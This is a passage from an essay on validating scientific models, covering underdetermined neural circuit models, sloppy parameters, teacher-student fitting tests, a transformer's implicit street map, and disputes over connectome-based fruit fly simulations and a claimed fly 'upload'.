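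About 20% of the simulated circuits, 4,047,375, burst in the right order. The team then applied a stricter test, based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed only if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and the gaps between bursts, all lay within two standard deviations of the lobsters' mean. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. They included all 150 possible combinations of model neurons. Six of the seven synapses still took every strength from absent to 100 nS, though some strengths were more common than others. The rhythm constrained the seventh synapse, from LP to PY, much more tightly, and it exceeded 3 nS in only 0.1% of the accepted circuits. Earlier experiments had found that this synapse is weak in the real animal too.

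The acceptance ranges were wide because they had to cover 99 different animals. A cycle could last anywhere from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. A modeller with recordings from a single lobster would have a narrower target, so Prinz and colleagues also tested narrower ranges. They picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit, and for each one collected all the circuits that differed from it by less than 10% on every feature. These groups contained 534, 633 and 207 circuits, and in each group most synapses still varied over the whole range.

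The result also holds in a more abstract kind of network. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a search for pyloric rhythms in such networks. Seven of the 15 network parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range, even among circuits with similar timing.

Prinz and colleagues suggested that real lobsters may differ from one another in the same way. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich dispute this and question whether searching a database of models can settle it. The dispute matters less for validation than it may seem, because even if every lobster had identical synapses, a modeller who had only the rhythm could not tell which of the 452,516 circuits was the lobster's.

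Wiring can be as ambiguous as strength. In *Understanding Brains*, Eve Marder recalls that she and Judith Eisen once found "to our horror" that nine wiring diagrams of three types of pyloric neuron fitted all their recordings. They found the right one by inactivating neurons with light, one at a time and in pairs. Interventions like this are often the best way to resolve such ambiguity.

### A model built from averages

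Underdetermination also causes trouble for modellers who measure parameters directly. Because one experiment can rarely measure every parameter in one cell, they usually combine averages from many cells. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) tested this approach in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*. They built 2,000 model neurons by drawing five ion channel conductances at random, and 164 of them fired in slow bursts with exactly one spike per burst. The team treated these 164 as if they were recordings of one type of cell from 164 animals and averaged their conductances. A new neuron built from the averages fired three spikes per burst instead of one.

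The reason is that a cell needs plenty of two conductances to fire a second spike in the burst, one for sodium and one for a type of potassium channel called the delayed rectifier. Cells with one spike therefore have little of at least one of them. On a graph of sodium against potassium conductance, these cells form an L along the two axes, and their average falls in the empty space between its arms. One of the cells in the study had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20 (in millisiemens per square centimetre), and another had 50 and 100. A cell midway between them has 225 and 60, which is a good deal of both.

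Sampling within one standard deviation of the mean, the usual allowance for uncertainty, did not help much. The team drew 500 more neurons this way, taking correlations into account, and only 28% fired one spike per burst. Looking at each conductance separately would not have revealed the problem either, because the cells did not form two distinct groups on either one.

Averaging does not always fail. In the same study, the average of all the two-spike cells fired two spikes, and the same was true of cells that fired more. Nobody knows how common the failure is in real tissue, but conductances there do vary. In 22 recordings of one identified crab neuron, three potassium conductances each varied about three- to fourfold. Golowasch and colleagues suggest that when modellers tune a model to get the right behaviour, they may sometimes be correcting for bad averages rather than bad measurements.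 Testing this requires measuring several conductances in the same cell, which is hard.

### Stiff and sloppy directions

In the synapse example, the data do not constrain how the total divides between *n* and *g*. More often, some combinations of parameters do affect the output, but only slightly. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues measured how common this is in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007).

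Their method starts from χ², the average squared difference between the model's output at some parameter values θ and its output at the published values. At the published values χ² is zero, and it rises as the parameters move away. How fast it rises in each direction depends on its curvature matrix, the Hessian:

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²χ² / (∂ log θᵢ ∂ log θⱼ)

The logarithms make the changes relative, so that doubling one parameter counts the same as doubling another. For the two synapse parameters, the misfit is

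χ² = (log n + log g − log G)²

and all four entries of the matrix are 2. Such a matrix has two eigenvectors, which are directions in parameter space, and each has an eigenvalue that gives the curvature along it. One direction multiplies *n* and *g* by the same factor. Its eigenvalue is 4, so the fit gets worse quickly. The other multiplies *n* by some factor and divides *g* by the same factor. Its eigenvalue is 0, and the fit never gets worse.

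Parameters can move a distance proportional to 1/√λ along a direction before the misfit reaches a given size, where λ is that direction's eigenvalue. Directions with a large λ are called stiff, and those with a small λ are called sloppy. Gutenkunst and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for 17 published models of biological systems such as circadian clocks and cell division, with about ten to more than 200 parameters each. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so parameters could move over 1,000 times as far along the sloppiest direction as along the stiffest. The eigenvalues were also spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no natural cutoff between important and unimportant combinations of parameters. Most directions mixed many parameters, so a modeller cannot simply delete a few sloppy parameters.

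Many parameters can remain uncertain even with much more data of the same kind. The team calculated how precisely each model's parameters could be estimated from data that the model could match perfectly, with 100 data points per parameter and a 10% error on each point. In most of the models, many parameters would still have a 95% confidence interval whose upper end was more than double its lower end.

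A model can still make precise predictions when its individual parameters are poorly constrained. One of the 17 models, which Kevin Brown and colleagues had built earlier, describes how rat cells respond to growth factors. They fitted its 48 parameters to only 68 data points. Every parameter's confidence interval spanned more than a factor of 50, yet the model made precise predictions about what the cells would do after certain interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. The fit had constrained the stiff combinations of parameters, and the predictions depended almost entirely on those.

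Measuring the parameters one at a time was much less efficient. For one prediction in that model, 24 of the parameters matter. To make the prediction about as narrow as the fit had made it, an experimenter would have to measure all 24 to within 25%. Leaving any one of about 18 of them uncertain by a factor of 1,000 could make the prediction useless.

That result is worrying for anyone who builds a brain model from separately measured parts, as the Blue Brain team did. The rule against refitting keeps errors visible, but it also removes the protection of fitting all the parameters together. It is not known whether the cortex models are as fragile as the growth-factor model, which describes signalling inside a cell, so its numbers may not apply to the cortex.

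An experiment chosen to pin down the sloppy directions may depend on a detail that the modeller left out, and then no parameter values fit well. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* that the relevant mechanisms differ from one experiment to the next. A poor fit is a setback for someone who wants a working model, but it is useful for validation because it exposes an omission that the earlier data had hidden.

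### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can't check whether a model fitted to data from a real brain has found the right mechanism, because they don't know what that mechanism is. They can, however, test the fitting method on a simulated network that they built themselves, called the teacher, which stands in for the real system. They record part of the teacher's activity, fit a second network, the student, to those recordings, and compare the student with the parts of the teacher that they had kept hidden.

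*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) used this design to test how much we can learn about neural activity from a connectome. Modellers working from a wiring diagram have to infer whether each connection excites or inhibits and guess how synapse counts translate into strength, as the review *Connectomes* notes. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar focused on another gap, the missing information about individual neurons. They gave the student the teacher's connectome but not parameters such as each neuron's gain (how steeply its output rises with its input) and bias. Two of the teachers had wiring from real fruit flies, one from a larval circuit for movement and the other from the adult circuit for sensing head direction.

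Wiring alone does not always determine how such a network behaves. For example, *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* reports that a model with the full connectome but random cell parameters predicted well whether cells prefer light or dark, but poorly which direction of motion they prefer. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar combined the connectome with recordings. After they fitted the student to the activity of a small number of the teacher's neurons, it predicted the activity of the unrecorded ones well above chance. The same procedure failed without the connectome.

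The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe what all the neurons are doing. If 10,000 neurons mix the same five patterns in different proportions, we can learn a lot from a few well-chosen recordings. The theory also identifies which neurons would be most informative to record next. This is encouraging for brain modelling, since recording from a few neurons is far easier than from all of them. But "well above chance" is a modest standard, and some uses will need a much higher one.

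Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, a 2024 conference paper, obtained a much less encouraging result for students that have no connectome. Their teachers were circuits that add up an input over time, as an animal might when it weighs evidence before a decision. Both kinds of teacher follow the same equation,

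τ · dz/dt = −z + Jz + bu

where *z* is the activity of the neurons, *J* their connections, *u* the input and *b* the weights through which it arrives. Left alone, each neuron's activity fades over the time τ. The two kinds of circuit keep a memory for longer than that by different means.

In a line attractor, the connections between neurons exactly cancel the fading of activity along one direction, so a running total stays constant until new input changes it. In a feedforward chain, each group of neurons passes its activity to the next, and the memory lasts until the activity reaches the end of the chain.

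The team recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a model with five hidden variables, a standard type of model for such data. The fit to the recordings was excellent in both cases. But when the team examined the fitted models, both appeared to be line attractors. The usual evidence for one is a single time constant much longer than the rest, where each is

τ̂ = τ / |1 − Re λ̂|

and λ̂ is an eigenvalue of the fitted connections. Earlier work had taken a twofold gap between the longest and the second longest as a sign of a line attractor. Both fitted models had a gap of more than 64-fold. In the real chain all the eigenvalues are zero, so it has no slow direction at all.

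The error occurs because the student has too few variables to form a long chain, so fitting makes it a line attractor. Suppose τ is 10 milliseconds. A chain of five hidden variables can then hold a memory for about 50 milliseconds. If the recorded activity changes over a full second, five variables can reproduce it only with an eigenvalue near 0.99, which gives a time constant of 10/0.01 = 1,000 milliseconds.

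Qian and colleagues also studied circuits driven by random noise, and they repeat the main results in a shorter version of the paper, *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs*. When the teacher was a line attractor, the student recovered it even from 5% of the neurons. When the teacher was a long chain, the student came closer to a false line attractor as the chain grew longer. For some other teachers, whose connections were built from only two or three patterns, the student matched the recorded activity almost perfectly but had a false line or plane attractor. Finding a line attractor in a fitted model is therefore weak evidence that the brain contains one, because other circuits can produce the same result. Qian and colleagues also warn that neuroscientists commonly choose the smallest number of hidden variables that explains enough of the variance.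 This makes false attractors more likely, and a high explained variance does not reveal them.

The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar gave the student the whole wiring diagram and found that recordings could fill in the rest, while Qian and colleagues gave it neither the wiring nor enough variables to copy the teacher. The first study also judged the student by its predictions of hidden activity, and the second by the kind of mechanism it contained, so a student might do well on one test and badly on the other.

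The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes whole brain emulation, wants to turn such tests into a public benchmark. Its newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), describes a planned Brain Emulation Challenge, for which the foundation generates synthetic brains and the kind of data a laboratory would collect from them. Researchers would reconstruct each brain from the data and then learn where they went wrong. As of December 2025, the foundation was nearing the launch. It argues that collecting data is no longer the only bottleneck, and that "there is currently no validated working model of any brain", even one with a few hundred neurons.

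Failing a test of this kind is more informative than passing one. If a method finds the wrong mechanism in a clean simulated circuit, there is little reason to trust it on a real one, which is noisier and more complicated. Finding the right mechanism shows only that the method works on the kinds of systems the test's designers thought of. A real brain may not be one of them. Its neurons have branching dendrites, and chemicals such as dopamine change how they respond from moment to moment. Even if a student recovers gains and biases perfectly, a gain and a bias may not be enough to describe a real neuron. Designers can make the test harder by giving the teacher features that the student lacks, but only features they know about.

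### The street map inside a route predictor

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on AI models, using a city whose map they already had. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Given an origin, a destination and the turns so far, but no map, the networks learned to predict the next turn. Their predictions were legal nearly 100% of the time, and many of their routes were the shortest possible.

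Vafa and colleagues argued that legal next turns are weak evidence that a network has learned the map. Their example was a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a program that picks a column at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The team therefore tested longer sequences. A network that has learned the map should allow the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination, and different continuations after routes that end at different intersections. The transformers did badly on these tests. When the team reconstructed the street map implied by the transformers' routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. Performance also broke down when the routes included detours. The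 team concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true map.

That conclusion has not held up for the most accurate network, which the team had trained on random walks. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined that network's internal activity and found a largely faithful map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activity, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. To check for streets, they inserted the signal for one intersection, supplied a turn, and looked at which other intersection's signal grew most. The correct intersection's signal grew most for 77% of streets and was among the top five for 93%. They also changed the taxi's encoded position to a point next to its goal. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn then led to the goal in at least one trial. Requiring only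 one success per intersection is a lenient standard, but the result shows that the network uses the signals.

The network makes illegal turns because it misidentifies its location. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activity, so their signals overlap. The signal for the current intersection weakens late in a long ride that is still far from its goal, a situation that hardly ever occurs in the training data. The signal for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network chooses a turn that is legal there. Removing this interference cut the probability of an illegal turn by 80% in one common type of failure. Beckmann and colleagues also examined 94 pairs of routes that had failed the test of equal continuations, and found that the network had correctly placed both routes at the same intersection in every pair.

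So the result of a test designed to show that good output can hide a bad map was itself underdetermined. A bad map and a good map with poor tracking would both produce impossible streets, and Vafa and colleagues had only the output. Their practical warning still holds, because the network fails on detours whatever the cause.

Vafa and other researchers followed this work with *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), which tests models by how they extrapolate. One model was trained on the orbits of planets. Kepler could predict where a planet would be next by continuing its ellipse, without Newton's later explanation of the force that produces the ellipse. The researchers gave the trained model a little new data on a related task and examined how it filled in the rest. Its guesses did not lean towards Newton's forces, as they should have if it had learned something like his mechanics.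 In simpler worlds, including the board game Othello, the models tended to group together positions that allow the same next moves.

Beckmann and colleagues saw similar grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar signals. But that network also had a good map, and the grouping even helped, since confusing two such intersections does no immediate harm. The orbit result may be sounder than the original taxi result because it concerns what the model does with a new task and not only what map its output implies, but it still does not show what the model contains.

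### Does the mechanism matter if the output is right?

An engineer might reply that what happens inside the model doesn't matter, as long as a taxi company gets legal routes and a robotics company learns which policy works.

The engineer is right for some uses, as Parker's idea of adequacy for a purpose implies. Anyone who needs only the total conductance *G* can use any of the three synapse models, and the growth-factor model made good predictions with parameters that nobody would defend.

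But the reply assumes that people will use the model only where they have checked its output, and they build simulations largely to study cases they haven't checked. The taxi network was right about 99% of single turns. When Beckmann and colleagues gave it destinations much farther away than those in its training, it made an illegal turn on 8.5% of rides. When they kept forcing it off its preferred route, it did so on 25.6%. A company that had checked only ordinary rides would not have known that detours caused these errors until a road closed.

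The reply also fails when the mechanism is what people want to know. Neuroscientists fit models to recordings partly to find out whether a brain area contains a line attractor, and an excellent fit to the activity doesn't help if the model gets that wrong. The right way to fix a model also depends on its mechanism. If the taxi network had a bad map, its developers might give it more data on streets, but its trouble is keeping track of its position, so training it on longer rides with more detours seems more likely to help.

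Gutenkunst and colleagues recommend making each prediction with many parameter sets that fit the data, instead of only the best one. The three synapse models all give 6 nS for the intact connection, so the ambiguity doesn't affect that prediction. After the drug they give 0, 3 and 4.5 nS, so a modeller knows not to trust any of those predictions. However, this check covers only the mechanisms that the equations allow. Gutenkunst and colleagues note that a single pathway in a model can be adjusted to stand in for two parallel pathways in the cell.

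The check is harder to apply to a learned world model, which has too many parameters for anyone to explore all the good fits. A developer can train several copies from different random starting points, but they may all learn the same wrong rule. Suppose that in every training video, a cup moves whenever the robot's gripper closes near it. A world model could learn that closing the gripper moves the cup, whether or not the fingers touch it. Its videos would look right for policies that grasp well, but a new policy that always closes the gripper just short of the cup would succeed in simulation and fail on the real robot.

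## Tests that a wrong model would also pass: the simulated fruit fly

If every policy in a test grasps well, the test cannot tell the world model with the faulty cup rule from a correct one. How well a test separates right models from wrong ones depends on the ratio

P(pass if the model is right) / P(pass if the model is wrong)

A test is discriminating if a right model is much more likely to pass it than a wrong one. Suppose someone gives a model a 20% chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 4. A pass multiplies those odds by the probability that a right model passes divided by the probability that a wrong one does. If those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, the ratio is 1.06, and a pass raises the 20% to about 21%. If a wrong model passes with probability only 0.05, the ratio is 19, and a pass raises the 20% to about 83%.

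The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes a similar demand without assigning probabilities to theories. She argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning it would very probably have exposed an error in the claim if there was one. Many impressive demonstrations are not severe tests. For instance, a realistic-looking video is a weak test of a world model, because a model can learn how scenes look without learning what effects actions have.

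Researchers can't easily estimate how often a wrong model would pass a test, because models can be wrong in so many ways. They usually run the same test on a null model, a substitute that lacks the feature they want to credit for the result. For a brain model, this might be the same network with its connections shuffled, or a rule that always gives the same answer. The conclusion depends heavily on which null model they choose, as several recent simulations of the fruit fly show.

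### A brain model with one free parameter

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from FlyWire, a connectome of the adult fly's brain. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up their inputs, gradually forget them, and fire when the voltage reaches a threshold:

τₘ · dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

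τₛ · dg/dt = −g

Here *v* is the voltage, *v*₀ its resting value of −52 millivolts (mV), and *g* the recent input from synapses. The time constants τₘ and τₛ are 20 and 5 milliseconds. A neuron fires at −45 mV and then resets. Each time it fires, it changes *g* in a downstream neuron by

Δg = ± n × 0.275 mV

where *n* is the number of synapses between the two. The sign is plus for excitatory neurons and minus for inhibitory ones. The team took it from software that infers each neuron's transmitter from electron-microscope images, and counted GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. By these equations, a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only through a connection of about 160 synapses, so usually several spikes have to arrive close together.

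The 0.275 mV is the model's only free parameter. The team chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second drive the motor neuron MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the fly's proboscis. The model therefore matches that response because it was calibrated to do so, but the team kept the same value for everything else, including the separate circuit that flies use to groom their antennae.

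Shiu and colleagues compared the model's predictions with earlier experiments and with new ones, in which they used light to switch chosen neurons on or off in living flies.

| Prediction | Result in living flies |
|---|---|
| Ten cell types known to trigger feeding respond to sugar | Right for 10 of 10 |
| Activating those ten types drives MN9 | The model predicted this for only 8 of 10 |
| In a screen of 106 cell types, 11 drive MN9 and 95 do not | Right for 10 of the 11 and 91 of the 95 |
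| Silencing any of six cell types weakens the response to water | Right for 5 of 6 |
| Silencing any of five others does not | Right for 4 of 5 |
| Taste neurons called Ir94e inhibit feeding, but cannot stop it when sugar is strong | Right on both points |
| Of two groups of touch-sensitive antennal neurons, only one strongly drives the grooming neuron aBN1 | Right |

Of these tests, the aBN1 one is the hardest for a wrong model to pass. The two groups of neurons make 103 and 78 synapses onto aBN1, so someone who only counted direct synapses would expect both to affect it substantially. In the full model, the group with 78 synapses also excites three inhibitory neurons that suppress aBN1. When the team recorded from aBN1 in flies, that group did not activate it strongly, which matches the model. Nobody had yet silenced the three inhibitory neurons in a fly to check the explanation.

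The Ir94e result is also informative, because earlier research had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. But it depends on the assumption that glutamate is inhibitory. When the team treated glutamate as excitatory, the predicted inhibition disappeared for both Ir94e and bitter-sensing neurons.

Some of the model's errors follow from its design. Its neurons are silent unless something drives them, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. In real flies, activating a cell type called Phantom triggers feeding, perhaps by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, but the model cannot reproduce this effect.

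### Where the 91% and the 95% come from

Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could test agreed with experiment. Most of these predictions come from a screen of 106 cell types. Only 14 of the types made flies lift the rostrum, so a rule that always predicts no lift would be right for 92 of the 106, or 87%. The brain model was right for 101, or 95%.

The small gap between 87% and 95% understates how well the model did. It found 10 of the 14 active types with one false alarm, whereas the rule finds none and picking 11 types at random would find one or two. Shiu and colleagues put the model's accuracy at 84% when the screen is left out.

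Both percentages later appeared in publicity for Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that connected the model to a simulated body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), wrote that the uploaded fly has "91% behavior accuracy". That number matches the result for the 164 predictions, but those came from a brain model without a body, and most of them concern what happens when experimenters activate or silence particular neurons. Neither the announcement nor Eon's later technical post compares the embodied fly's behaviour with that of real flies.

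The 95% figure comes from Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross. In an excerpt published by Human Progress as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, he says the 2024 model predicted motor behaviour with "95% accuracy". Shiu and colleagues do not report that accuracy. The figure is most likely based on the screen, where the model got 101 of 106 answers right. Always answering "no" on the same test would score 87%.

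The 2024 paper does include a control for the wiring. With the real connection weights, sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every simulation, but when the team shuffled the weights across the network, they did so in only 1 of 100. The difference is large, but the team had chosen the free parameter to produce this response with the real weights, and apparently did not retune it for the shuffled ones. The control also doesn't show how many of the 164 predictions a shuffled network would get right. It might do fairly well in the screen, since MN9 would hardly ever fire and the network would predict "no" almost every time.

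The team tested the free parameter separately. Raising or lowering it by 30%, with the sensory input adjusted to compensate, gave accuracies of 88% and 85%, so the results do not depend on its exact value.

### Thirty-two cell types out of thirty-two

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modeled part of the fly's visual system in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, wired according to connectome data. Its remaining 734 parameters describe how each cell type responds and how strong a single synapse is. The team set them by training the network to detect motion in video clips, without any recordings from neurons. They trained 50 copies and compared the ten that detected motion best with 26 published studies of real cells.

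One comparison covered whether each cell type responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer. Experiments had established the answer for 32 types, and the models' median answer was right for all of them. Guessing by coin toss would get all 32 right about once in four billion attempts.

But coin flipping is too weak a null model. The networks with the real wiring and random parameters also predicted the light-or-dark preferences well, though not the preferred directions of motion. Other variants predicted the light-or-dark preferences well as long as they had the measured signs of the connections, even when they had to learn the strengths. The 32 correct answers are therefore good evidence that the signs carry this information, but almost no evidence that the training found the right parameters.

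The preferred direction of motion is a better test of the training, but training did not fully determine it. The 50 trained copies fell into three groups based on one type of motion-detecting cell, called T4c. The cell preferred upward motion in the first group, as it does in real flies, and downward motion in the second, and had no preference in the third. The groups' average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The group that matched real flies had the lowest error, but it was less than half a percent below that of the next-best group.

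### The "uploaded" fly

Andregg announced on 8 March 2026 that Eon Systems had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off itself, and eating, beside a display of flickering neurons. Two days later the company explained the system in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Philip Shiu, lead author of the 2024 brain model, helped build the system.

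The simulation runs in a loop. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the corresponding sensory neurons in the brain model. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program reads the activity of a few selected neurons. Most are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, oDN1 controls forward speed, and a group of antennal descending neurons starts grooming. The motor neuron MN9 stands for feeding. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

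In a real fly, more than 1,000 descending neurons carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, whose neurons turn them into coordinated leg movements. Eon's fly has no nerve cord. Its body comes from *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila* (Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues, 2024), and includes controllers that can already make it walk. Eon adapted controllers that had learned to imitate the movements of real flies. The brain model in effect sends them commands to go forward, turn or groom, and they determine how the legs move.

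Eon Systems' staff also chose by hand how strongly an event in the virtual world activates a sensory neuron, and how sharply the body turns when a descending neuron fires. The visual activity came from the model of Lappalainen and colleagues. Eon called this activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it had no substantial influence on what the fly did.

### A script in place of the brain

Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the connectome by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same, because the controllers produce the lifelike movements. The script would not steer the fly towards the food, but adding a rule to turn towards the stronger taste would probably fix that. NeuroMechFly's developers had already published a video of rather similar behaviour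 produced without a connectome.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that even a random generator's output could look like fly behaviour after passing through such a body. It also suggests that the virtual world may offer only one sensible action at a time, so the brain model would never have to choose. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, one of the creators of the visual-system model, said that any random network connected to the body in this way might generate a walking fly. He added that nobody could tell whether Eon's network was more accurate, because the company had not published the specifics.

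If the critics are right, a wrong brain model would have been almost as likely to pass this test as a right one, so the video is little evidence that the model is right. But their argument is still a prediction, because none of them reports having run the script or the random network in Eon's setup.

In the closest experiment to such a run, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected the 302-neuron connectome of the nematode *C. elegans* to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked, which shows that a realistic walk is not evidence that the brain is a fly's when a trained network links brain and body. The result applies less directly to Eon's work, because its post describes a hand-made link.

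Brunton's team wrote that a randomly connected network could do the job as well as the worm's. In the published reviews of *The digital sphinx*, the team's 2026 preprint, reviewers pointed out that the team had not tried this and asked it to run random and shuffled networks. One reviewer also asked how the team could have discovered that the model was meaningless if they had not known it from the start. Comparing the worm's network with random and shuffled ones would have been one way.

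Eon conceded much of the criticism. In its technical post, it warns against reading the results as proof that structure alone can recover the fly's whole range of behaviour, and calls the system a platform for research and demonstration. Shiu told The Transmitter that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model. Andregg answered that uploading has levels. Preserving Hope objects that the 2024 brain model would then have been a partial upload even before it had a body, and so would any model built on anatomical wiring. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had advised the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence.

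Part of the dispute is about terminology. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Shiu co-wrote, distinguishes simulation from emulation. Both match a system's outputs, but an emulation does so by implementing the same internal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. A minimal brain emulation must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome, represent the diversity of cell types, use at least simple point neurons, and run at the timescale of spikes.

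Eon's brain model meets most of these conditions, but it gives every neuron the same electrical properties, so it seems to fall short on cell types. A video of behaviour cannot show whether the model's internal dynamics are the same as a real fly's. Neural recordings could, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has individually recorded at least 95% of the neurons in any animal's brain. For now the best evidence comes from partial recordings and from interventions like those in the 2024 paper.

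### Replacing the part under test

The critics' argument suggests a general remedy, which is to replace the part of the simulation credited with the result with something trivial, keep everything else the same, and see whether the result changes. If it doesn't, the test provides no evidence about that part, which may still be good. The comparison with simplified neurons that the Blue Brain papers lack would be a check of this kind.

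Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Santa Cruz, did this for a fly in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They simulated 172,433 neurons from a connectome that includes the nerve cord, kept the neuron parameters of the 2024 model, and placed the network in the NeuroMechFly body. Twenty simulated flies, each with its own random input, searched nine arenas with 32 odour sources in total. The team then repeated the search with substitutes.

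| Version | Share of sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired, with each neuron keeping its number of connections and their signs | 18% |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning | 11% |
| Random walk at the fly's own speed | 7% |
| Recorded leg commands, replayed from a rotated start with the senses off | 2% |

No rewired fly reached more than 11 sources, and no intact fly reached fewer than 27, so this test clearly separates the measured wiring from shuffled wiring. But replacing the mushroom body with a fixed number gives a result that matters for interpreting the 95%. The fly turns by a rule the team wrote by hand, which multiplies the difference in odour between left and right by a number called the valence. The network contributes the valence, which the program calculates from the mushroom body's output neurons. In a separate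 arena with three sources, flies without a mushroom body reached none. When the team fixed the valence at 1.44, close to the intact fly's 1.41, all 20 of these flies reached all three.

For this task, then, a single constant can replace the mushroom body. The shuffled network shows that the measured wiring matters for producing a high valence, but the simulated fly needs nothing else from that wiring to find the odour. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that the connectome computes the turn.

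The intact network also finds the odour even though its internal activity is very unrealistic. Any odour makes 68% of its Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body, fire, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. The odour-finding test did not reveal this problem, but a control in a learning experiment did. After the team paired an odour with a simulated punishment signal, none of 20 simulated flies went to the odour, but neither did any of the 20 that had received the signal alone. The Kenyon cells fired whether or not there was an odour, so the flies had not learned to associate the odour with the punishment. When the team cut the strength of one class of synapses to 15%, all 20 flies that had received the signal alone still went to the odour, and none of the 20 that had received both did.

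A control also doesn't correct for a badly chosen criterion. The team tested 15 pathways with known roles, without the simulated body, and wrote down the criteria beforehand. A result counted only if it disappeared in the rewired network. Seven pathways passed. For two of these, both involved in steering, the criterion was stronger drive to the legs on the side of the activated neuron. But in the simulated body, stronger drive on one side turns the fly away from that side, whereas real flies turn towards the side of the activated neuron.

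Whether a comparison is fair depends on how much the substitute is tuned. The rewired flies had a weak but positive valence of 0.11, and when the team fixed the valence at 1.44, 17 of 20 found all three sources in the smaller arena. A turning rule with a higher gain might therefore have helped them considerably. Minnick and colleagues deliberately fitted nothing, arguing that fitting makes it impossible to ask how much the wiring explains by itself. That is a good reason for testing the wiring as measured. But for a system like Eon's, whose makers adjusted the links between brain and body by hand, the substitute should get the same amount of adjustment.

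The test must also be one that a simple substitute for the brain model could fail. In Eon's video, the fly eats when it detects sugar and grooms when it detects dust, rules that anybody could have written in advance. The 2024 model made a less obvious prediction, that bitter-sensing neurons would stop a fly from responding to strong sugar but Ir94e neurons would not, and living flies behaved as predicted. Testing an embodied fly on such conflicts could show whether its brain model adds anything beyond a script written by someone who had not seen the results.

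## Predicting the effect of an intervention

Most of the 2024 fly model's credibility comes from interventions on living flies. No number of recordings of undisturbed behaviour can replace such tests, as a driving log with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a carmaker logs 1,000 moments of ordinary driving. In 900 of them the road is empty and the driver carries on. In the other 100 there is an obstacle and the driver brakes, but ten of these drivers brake too late and crash. The carmaker then fits a model to predict crashes. Because drivers in the log always brake for an obstacle and never brake otherwise, two very different models fit it perfectly, one that uses only the driver's action and one that uses only whether there is an obstacle.

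| Road | Action | Moments in log | Crashes in log | Action-only model | Road-only model | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Drive on | 900 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Empty | Brake | 0 | – | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Obstacle | Brake | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Obstacle | Drive on | 0 | – | 0% | 10% | 100% |

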